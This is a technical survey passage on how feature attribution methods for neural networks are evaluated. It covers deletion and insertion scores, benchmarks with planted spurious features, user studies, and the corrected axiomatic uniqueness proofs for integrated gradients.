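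Tomsett and colleagues also tried a test that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the score with the pixel's attribution. Its results agreed only weakly with those of the removal test, and slightly disagreed when the removal test started with the least relevant pixels. They caution that results from one small network can show only that such metrics are sometimes unreliable, and recommend repeating the checks on each new model and dataset.

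Deletion scores can also fail to distinguish good methods from random masks. In an ImageNet experiment from *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random mask scored 0.13, where lower is better. SmoothGrad scored 0.08 and gradient times input 0.10, while the two versions of the paper's own method scored 0.13 and 0.21.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers now test image attributions without retraining, using the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. A small area under the deletion curve is good. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under it is good. Insertion in reverse is the same as removing the least relevant pixels first.

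*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes the two scores as widely adopted. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use zeros as the fill for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion, which they call the standard. Some researchers still use ROAR, and Song and colleagues cite an example from 2025.

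The choice of fill remains disputed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. If the fill is zero, removing a feature subtracts its weight times its value from the output, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give the best possible ranking. If the test instead adds random noise to the feature, the effect depends on the weight but not on the feature's value, so the plain gradient is best. The fill determines whether the best ranking follows the coefficients or the contributions, which gave opposite rankings in the example of the two investments.

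Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found a worse problem with the insertion test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. The methods that scored best were those that quickly made the image look normal again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images still close to normal. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. They designed a fill for each network that activates none of the features in its second-to-last layer, and this improved the trade-off.

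*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. The result then depends less on one arbitrary choice, but the average combines scores that measure different things. Researchers also test attributions for language models by deleting words from prompts, and Song and colleagues caution that the biases they found in images may take another form in text.

Researchers have also begun to produce attributions by optimising the test score. Møller and colleagues train a network to output maps with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. They report that the maps also pass a randomisation test, which is useful independent evidence because a method built to maximise the insertion score is expected to score well on it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the curve, then examines the classifier's hidden layers. It argues that a high score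 shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that one sequence of images. The classifier may process those partial images differently from the full photograph, even if it predicts the same class.

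## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a deletion test, researchers remove features and infer from the effect which ones mattered. They can also build the data or the network so that they know in advance which features the network uses, and then check whether an attribution method identifies those features.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the network may learn to use the timestamp. A researcher can create the same situation by adding a mark to every positive image. The attributions should then highlight the mark.

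Before scoring any method, the researcher has to check that the network uses the mark. The network may have learned the medical signs instead, and a map that highlights a tumour would then be correct but get a bad score. This can happen even when the mark correlates perfectly with the label, because the network might reach the same accuracy with either.

### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each combination, so the object gives no clue to the scene. One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Yang and Kim then measured their accuracy with one part of the image missing:

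| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two low figures were inevitable, because those images contain no information about the label and guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The high figures are more useful, because they show that the scene network did slightly better without the objects. It doesn't need them, although it may still react to them. Yang and Kim therefore claim only that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and they score methods on such comparisons.

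One score is the difference between the object's average attribution in the two networks. Grad-CAM scored highest among the attribution methods, followed by SmoothGrad. Another score, which uses only the scene network, is how often the pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this score.

For a third score, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output, although people could still see a dog. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog much more attribution than the scenery in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim suggest that integrated gradients and gradient times input are vulnerable to this error because they multiply by the input.

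This third test can penalise correct attributions. Suppose the dog consists of two pixels, one that raises the output by 3 and one that lowers it by 3. Attributions of 3 and −3 are exactly right, but Yang and Kim kept only positive values, so the dog would seem to matter.

They also trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every training image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was among the classes with dogs for every network. When the dog was missing from the test images, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 points in the networks with dogs in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points in the others. Grad-CAM's attributions to the dog followed this pattern closely, while those of the other methods changed much less. Because the dog's importance drops suddenly between six and seven classes, the experiment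 tests whether a method detects a large difference but provides little evidence about small ones.

### Planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted the kinds of faults a developer might want to find. To create one fault, they placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network could distinguish sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in images without animals, so they concluded that a correct map should give all its attribution to the background.

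They compared the maps of 15 methods with this ideal map by SSIM, on which identical images score 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, expected gradients 0.63, the plain gradient 0.62 and Kernel SHAP 0.58. They then tried a second ideal map, which weights the background by the method's own attributions for the same background without an animal. All methods scored at least 0.78 on this map, but a method can score well on it just by giving the background similar attributions with and without the animal. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the second map and 0.075 on the first.

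The 97% figure also shows only that the background is enough for the network, and the animal may be enough as well. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset, and it achieved high accuracy on the background alone, on the animals alone and on both together. A faithful map for such a network could highlight the animal. They add that a dog-shaped hole in the background still reveals that the missing animal is a dog.

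To test another bug, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the resulting network's maps of the mislabelled images with a correctly trained network's maps of the same images. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly use the maps to find the wrong labels. However, a network trained with a few wrong labels can still predict the true class, in which case its maps should stay much the same.

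They also applied networks to kinds of images they weren't trained on, such as a digit classifier to pictures of clothing. For integrated gradients, the resulting maps had an SSIM of 0.69 with those from a classifier trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of about zero. The maps looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, so anyone judging them by eye could have missed the mismatch.

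### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

To verify that a network used a known feature, Zhou and colleagues made the original content of the images useless for predicting the labels. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned each photograph a new label by coin toss, and then altered all the photographs with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

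They accept attributions anywhere an alteration could have occurred, because a network can also use the absence of a mark. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network may recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top.

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random pixels. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured what share of the total absolute attribution fell inside the altered region. They expected nearly 100%, but the best method, GradientSHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map with the same value everywhere would score 40%. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The comparison didn't include integrated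 gradients, but GradientSHAP is based on a close relative of it, expected gradients.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They also had trouble with faint alterations, which are the ones developers most need help with. As a network trained and its accuracy rose, only GradientSHAP gave steadily more attribution to the altered region, and it did so only for watermarks.

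The 100% target is too strict for some alterations, because the rest of the image can help a network to recognise them. Suppose photographs have an overall brightness of 0.5 or 0.8, and the alteration lowers the centre by 0.3. A centre of 0.5 may then belong to an altered bright photograph or an unaltered dark one, and only the edges show which. A faithful attribution for a network that compares the two would therefore credit the edges as well as the centre, but Zhou and colleagues would count the credit given to the edges as an error. This is less of a problem for watermarks, because a network can usually recognise text without knowing how bright the rest of the photograph is.

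In a further experiment, they kept each original label with probability r, so that the birds became partly informative. As a benchmark, they calculated Shapley values for a game with two players, the altered region and the rest of the image, in which the payoff is the network's accuracy. With r = 0.8 and a nearly perfect network, the region raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first, and from at most 0.8 to 1 if it is added second. Its average contribution is therefore at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, so it should get at least 70% of the credit.

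As r increased, GradientSHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that many maps fall outside the Shapley range. However, their game divides a network's accuracy on a dataset, while an attribution divides a single prediction, and the two don't have to agree.

They also tested attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words. Some people read these weights as attributions. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

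Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, researchers train a network that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it.

### Signals that the user does not suspect

In these tests the researcher knows where to look, but a developer inspecting a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the developer's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class.

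To check whether a network used the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. This tests the network's behaviour directly, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses other parts of the image.

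They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that credits only the signal. The table gives the SSIM for images that contain the signal:

| Signal and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on hand X-rays, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag on hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag on dog photographs, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
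| Tag on dog photographs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur on hand X-rays, spurious | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The values in the rows for normal networks should be low, because those networks don't rely on the tag. For the dog photographs, they are almost as high as the values for the spurious networks, and for the plain gradient they are even higher. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which barely responded to random weights in the 2018 tests, came closest to the ideal map for the tag but also produced the most false alarms.

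All four methods did badly on the blur, but an appendix to the paper lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the low figures are uncertain.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the case in which nobody suspects a signal by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal. If the maps are similar, a developer has no reason to become suspicious. On hand X-rays, the similarity score (SSIM) was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. These lower scores are hard to interpret, because two normal networks might also give different maps. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that this is true in general and argues that some explanations may be able to do so.

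### What users made of the maps

Two user studies tested whether people could use attribution maps to reject a faulty model. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

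Participants rejected models with wrong labels or random weights more firmly, but mainly because they saw that the predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise some dog breeds, but they might depend more on the maps in a field they don't know.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

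| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people slightly more doubtful about the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV had an advantage because its user has to name the concept to test, and the tag was one of the concepts shown.

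### Inputs that cannot matter

By cutting some of a network's connections, a researcher can test attributions without having to know what the network has learned. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange four images in a two-by-two grid and compute an attribution for the class in one cell. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

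In an ordinary network, every cell can affect the output. If two cells contain different kinds of dog, the score for one kind may depend on features of the other, and a map that highlights both could be faithful. Rao and colleagues therefore pass each image through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classifier. The other three cells can't influence that image's score, so any attribution they receive is an error. They also repeat the class of the top-left image in the bottom-right cell, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the network used it.

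The plain gradient, integrated gradients and exact Baseline Shapley always pass the test at the pixel level because they satisfy the dummy axiom. The test doesn't show whether their attributions inside the right cell are correct.

Grad-CAM can fail because it averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations. For example, a single activation map with one position per cell might have the values 2, 0, 0 and 2, where the last cell has the same class as the first. If the gradients of the first cell's score are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Half of the attribution goes to the last cell, which has no influence on that score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.

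Rao and colleagues also found that some published comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only a small part of the network, but apply gradient methods to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied all methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared. Smoothing the integrated gradients maps improved their scores considerably, as it does in deletion tests.

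For *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse and colleagues gained more control over the images by generating 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. They can produce the same bird without its beak, so they don't have to choose a colour to fill the gap. Because every complete bird has all five parts, removing one never turns it into another species.

This lets a researcher measure how much each part matters to a given network. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so a researcher could compute the exact Shapley value of every part from 32 pictures of the same bird. The values would apply to whole parts, so they wouldn't show which pixels of a wing matter.

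*AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings, so the researcher fully controls the correct answer. It acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real data and trained networks. These tests can reveal a fault in a method, but a method that passes them may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

### The scores compared

The table brings together the results for four kinds of method. A dash means that the study didn't include the method in that comparison:

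| Test | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | SHAP variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim: difference between object and scene networks | Below Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad | Below Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad | Highest of the attribution methods | – |
| Yang and Kim: pasted object gets less than the scenery | Below Grad-CAM and the gradient | Among the two best | Among the two best | – |
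| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020: similarity to the background | 0.70 | 0.62 | – | Kernel SHAP, 0.58 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022: similarity to the tag, hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues: share inside the altered region | – | Below 69% | Below 69% | GradientSHAP, 69% |
| Rao and colleagues: disconnected cells, from the formulas | Zero attribution | Zero attribution | Can get attribution | Zero for exact Baseline Shapley |

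No method did best in every test. Grad-CAM did best in tests of whether a whole object mattered, but its formula can assign importance to regions that have no influence. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient scored about the same on the hospital tag. The SHAP results come from different estimators, so GradientSHAP's good score is not evidence that Kernel SHAP works well.

### Comparison with human outlines

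Many researchers instead compare maps with outlines that people drew. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the outline of the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls this a test of plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person would consider important.

The rule for scoring ties can change which method does best. LIME and Kernel SHAP often give the same value to a whole patch of the image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may tie for the highest value. Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the outline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead draws one of the tied pixels at random, and most of the advantage of LIME and Kernel SHAP disappears. If 1,000 pixels tie and only 10 lie inside the outline, Quantus always counts a hit, while a random draw produces a hit 1% of the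 time.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues also ran such a test, measuring how well saliency maps locate disease. They tested seven methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs (Harvard Medical School, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). All seven methods located the conditions less well than radiologists did (Ridley, *Solving the 'black box'*).

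A low score of this kind can come from the network or from the attribution method. Suppose an X-ray shows a lesion and also carries a hospital tag:

| | Faithful method | Method that always highlights the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the lesion | Hit | Hit |
| Network uses the tag | Miss | Hit |

The faithful method gets the worse score, although it is the only one that could show a doctor that the network uses the tag. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted their own box test in 2016 for the same reason. A test with a planted tag avoids the problem because the researcher has already established what the network uses.

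The findings on Grad-CAM suggest that both the method and the network contribute to the errors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* reports that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on conditions that were small or had complex shapes, which the coarseness of its heat maps would explain. Grad-CAM also located a condition better when the network was more confident. This may reflect the network, since a confident network has probably found clearer signs of the disease. A score that combines the two is still useful to a hospital that wants to display the maps as a guide to where the disease is, because its doctors would see the combined result.

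## The uniqueness proofs and their correction, 2021 to 2025

Experimental tests give conflicting results about which attribution method is best, so the case for integrated gradients depends heavily on two uniqueness claims that Sundararajan and colleagues made in 2017. They claimed that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both claims are false as stated, but each becomes true with one more axiom.

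### What Friedman's theorem assumes

The 2017 paper relies on a theorem from Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, for the first claim instead of proving it, and remarks that sharing costs is the same problem as attribution with a zero baseline. The theorem states that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no demand reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such average.

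The theorem makes assumptions that are natural for costs but not for neural networks:

| Cost sharing | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The cost never falls when a demand rises | The output can rise or fall |
| The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing | The baseline can be any input, with any output |
| The cost function is smooth | ReLUs create kinks |
| Nobody pays a negative share | Attributions can be negative |

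Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out these differences in 2022 and showed that they invalidate the claim. The rule against negative shares can't hold for networks, because if the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness forces at least one attribution to be negative. But without that rule, the axioms also allow paths that double back.

### Paths that double back

Their counterexample is F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes around three sides of a square. The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, so the attributions are easy to add up:

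| Part of the path | Change | Slope | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | x₂ rises by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | x₁ rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | x₂ falls by 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | | 1 | −1 |

The method satisfies all four axioms. Like every path method, it is implementation invariant and complete. If a feature has no effect on the function, the slope with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature gets zero attribution. The path doesn't depend on the model, so linearity holds.

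Yet no average of monotone paths can give this result. On a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₂ stays at 0, so the slope with respect to x₁ is zero throughout. Every such path therefore gives 0 for both inputs, and so does any average of them.

The uniqueness claim still fails when Sensitivity(a) and affine scale invariance are added to the list. Another path from Lundstrom and colleagues goes once around all four sides of the square and then along the diagonal. For F = x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), it attributes −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂, while integrated gradients attributes 1/3 and 2/3. Stretching the path to fit other baselines and inputs makes it scale invariant. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the square collapses into a line segment and that feature gets the whole change in output, which satisfies Sensitivity(a). Ten circuits would give −9⅔ and 10⅔, which still add up to the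 correct total of 1. The same path disproves a similar uniqueness claim that Xu and colleagues made when they introduced blur integrated gradients in 2020.

### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. Both paths around the square violate the axiom because they give one feature a negative attribution, even though neither x₁·x₂ nor x₁·x₂² ever falls when a feature rises.

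With this axiom, the theorem holds for all smooth models and any baseline. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof turns each model into a cost-sharing problem. For example, with a zero baseline and features between 0 and 1, the output of F = x₁ − x₂² falls as x₂ rises, so Friedman's theorem doesn't apply. But the slope with respect to x₂ is never below −2, so F + 2x₂ never falls. Friedman's theorem covers both F + 2x₂ and 2x₂, and by linearity the attributions for F are those for F + 2x₂ minus those for 2x₂. If the baseline isn't zero, shifting and reversing the axes makes it zero. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

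Nobody has fully described which methods satisfy the original four axioms when the extra axiom is dropped. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that they are the averages over paths of limited length, whether or not the paths are monotone. The limit is necessary because an average over paths with more and more loops may have no finite value.

They did prove a weaker result that supports the use of gradients. If a method satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom, a feature's attribution can depend on a smooth model only through the model's slope with respect to that feature. Suppose two models have the same slope with respect to xᵢ everywhere. Their difference then doesn't depend on xᵢ, so xᵢ gets zero attribution for the difference by the dummy axiom, and by linearity it has the same attribution in both models.

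### When symmetry does not fix the path

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, had already objected to the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only to pairs of features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The 2017 proof considers only an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, where every pair of features meets this condition. For other inputs, a method can use a different path without violating the axiom.

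They give a path from p to q that is straight when the two features match at both ends and curved otherwise. For features whose values rise from p to q, it is

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) − t(1 − t)·[(p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²]

For the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the bracket equals 0.25, so γ₁ = 0.75t + 0.25t² and γ₂ = 0.25t + 0.25t². Both features increase throughout. The function F = x₁·x₂ is symmetric and outputs 0.5 at (1, 0.5). Along this path, x₁ receives an attribution of 11/48 (about 0.229) and x₂ receives 13/48 (about 0.271). Integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each.

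Lerma and Lucas say that their paths are always monotone, which isn't quite right. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.1), for example, the second feature starts by falling below zero. Their objection doesn't depend on this, because the path to (1, 0.5) is monotone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also give a path that is monotone for all inputs between 0 and 1:

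γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For the same function and input, it gives 0.4 and 0.1, so a path method that preserves symmetry can differ greatly from integrated gradients. Lerma and Lucas nevertheless call their own path artificial and see no reason to replace the straight line, the simplest path that preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping two features' values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions, but paths other than the straight line still satisfied it. Adding affine scale invariance rules those paths out. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units turns the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Every pair of features then matches at both ends, so symmetry forces all features to change equally along the path, which makes it a straight line. Changing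 the units back leaves the line straight. Any feature that equals its baseline value stays fixed on a monotone path and gets zero attribution.

In the example, halving the unit of the second feature changes the input to (1, 1) and the function to x₁·x₂/2. Lerma and Lucas's path is then straight and gives 0.25 to each feature. Their method therefore violates affine scale invariance, because its attributions for the same model change with the units.

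### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four characterisations, which are sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Main idea | Full set of axioms |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and the use of a single path |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
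| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | Linearity, a rule for dividing monomials and a continuity condition |

The characterisation by proportionality corrects a claim that Sundararajan and Najmi made in 2020. They reduced attribution to two cost-sharing problems and assumed that the shares in both would be non-negative. But the two axioms they used for this step also allow a method that credits a single feature with F(x′) − F(x), which has the wrong sign and breaks the assumption. Non-decreasing positivity excludes this method.

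Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model's slope in one feature is everywhere at least as large as another model's slope in some other feature, the first feature must get at least as much attribution per unit of change from the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), both features have the same slope everywhere, so they must get the same attribution per unit. Integrated gradients gives both features 36 per unit, while Baseline Shapley gives them 34 and 46.

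Symmetric monotonicity also makes it possible to calculate attributions without an integral. Take x₁·x₂ at the input (a, b) with a zero baseline. Its slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, the same as the slope of x₁²/2 with respect to x₁. Since x₁²/2 depends only on x₁, x₁ gets all of its output, a²/2, or a/2 per unit of input. By the axiom, x₂ must also get a/2 per unit in x₁·x₂, for a total of ab/2, half of the output. The proof extends this kind of comparison to all monomials and then to smooth functions. For ReLU networks, it needs either the additional assumption of non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks.

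### Dividing a monomial by its exponents

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁²·x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, where the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients divides this output between the inputs in proportion to their exponents, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. At the point (2t, 2t) on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to x₁ is 100·(2t)⁹⁹·2t = 100·2¹⁰⁰·t¹⁰⁰. The average of t¹⁰⁰ between 0 and 1 is 1/101, and x₁ changes by 2, so integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and x₂ the remaining 1/101.

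The fourth characterisation turns this division into an axiom. Linearity extends it to polynomials, which are sums of monomials. A continuity condition extends it to other functions: as a Taylor polynomial around the baseline gains more terms, its attributions must approach those of the function itself. For x₁·exp(x₂) at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the calculation is:

| Term | Value | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
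|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| x₁·x₂²/2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| x₁·x₂³/6 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| All later terms | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Total | 2.718 | 1.718 | 1.000 |

The integral gives the same answer. The slope with respect to x₁ is exp(x₂), whose average along the line is e − 1, or about 1.718.

This characterisation works only if the Taylor series converges from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn wrongly assume that it does for every analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. The sigmoid function is analytic, but its Taylor series around zero diverges for inputs beyond π. For a single sigmoid with an input of 5, even integrated gradients fails the continuity condition.

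The rule for monomials also comes close to assuming the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it equitable to divide credit in proportion to the exponents and naive to divide it equally. But x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ falls to zero if either feature returns to its baseline value, which is a good reason to divide the credit equally. If the rule were equal division, the same kind of argument would single out Baseline Shapley wherever the series converges.

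### The maximum of two equal inputs

The characterisations cover ReLU networks only where integrated gradients is defined. It is undefined, for example, for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the straight line from baseline to input runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives don't exist.

To exclude such problems, the 2017 paper required the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this isn't enough. The maximum of two inputs is differentiable everywhere in the plane except on one line, but the path can lie on that line. Even with a single feature, Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for smooth paths if the function is Lipschitz continuous and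 differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

A program still returns attributions for the maximum, because software libraries usually set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. But the attributions depend on how the programmer wrote the function. They are 0 and 1 with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and 1 and 0 with ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both formulas compute the same function, so in practice the method violates implementation invariance here.

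One remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, a smooth function that approaches the ReLU as α grows. Its slope at zero is 1/2 for every α, so both formulas give 1/2 to each input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the attributions of the softplus version approach those of the original network whenever the line meets the kinks at no more than a negligible set of points. This result doesn't cover the diagonal, where the original network's attributions are undefined. Dividing the credit equally there is a reasonable convention, but a small change in the input can remove the equal split. At (1.001, 1), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁.

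### Choosing between axioms

A uniqueness theorem singles out a method only for those who accept its axioms, and different axioms can lead to different methods. In *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1999) start from additivity and the dummy axiom and derive three methods by adding different requirements. Adding scale invariance and demand monotonicity leads to the random-order method behind Baseline Shapley. Adding demand monotonicity and a cap on each user's share when the goods are alike leads to serial cost sharing. Adding scale invariance and proportionality leads to the Aumann–Shapley method, and so to integrated gradients.

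Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that probably no single attribution method is best, and suggest using integrated gradients where its distinctive axioms fit the application. They also admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It suits the two households that share an electricity meter, but is harder to justify for a patient's age and blood pressure, because their sum has no meaning.

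Each characterisation takes the baseline as given, so none of them helps with choosing it. The theorems also do not show that an attribution answers a user's question. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ are readings from two sensors, and an engineer wants to know how much the output would fall if either sensor failed and returned its baseline value of zero. The output would fall to zero in both cases, but integrated gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂.

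## The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods, 2022 to 2024

The uniqueness theorems show which methods satisfy which axioms, but not what a user can infer about a model from the attributions. Users commonly try to infer how the output would change if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for this purpose, attributions from any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, may be no better than a random guess. *PNAS* published the paper in January 2024.

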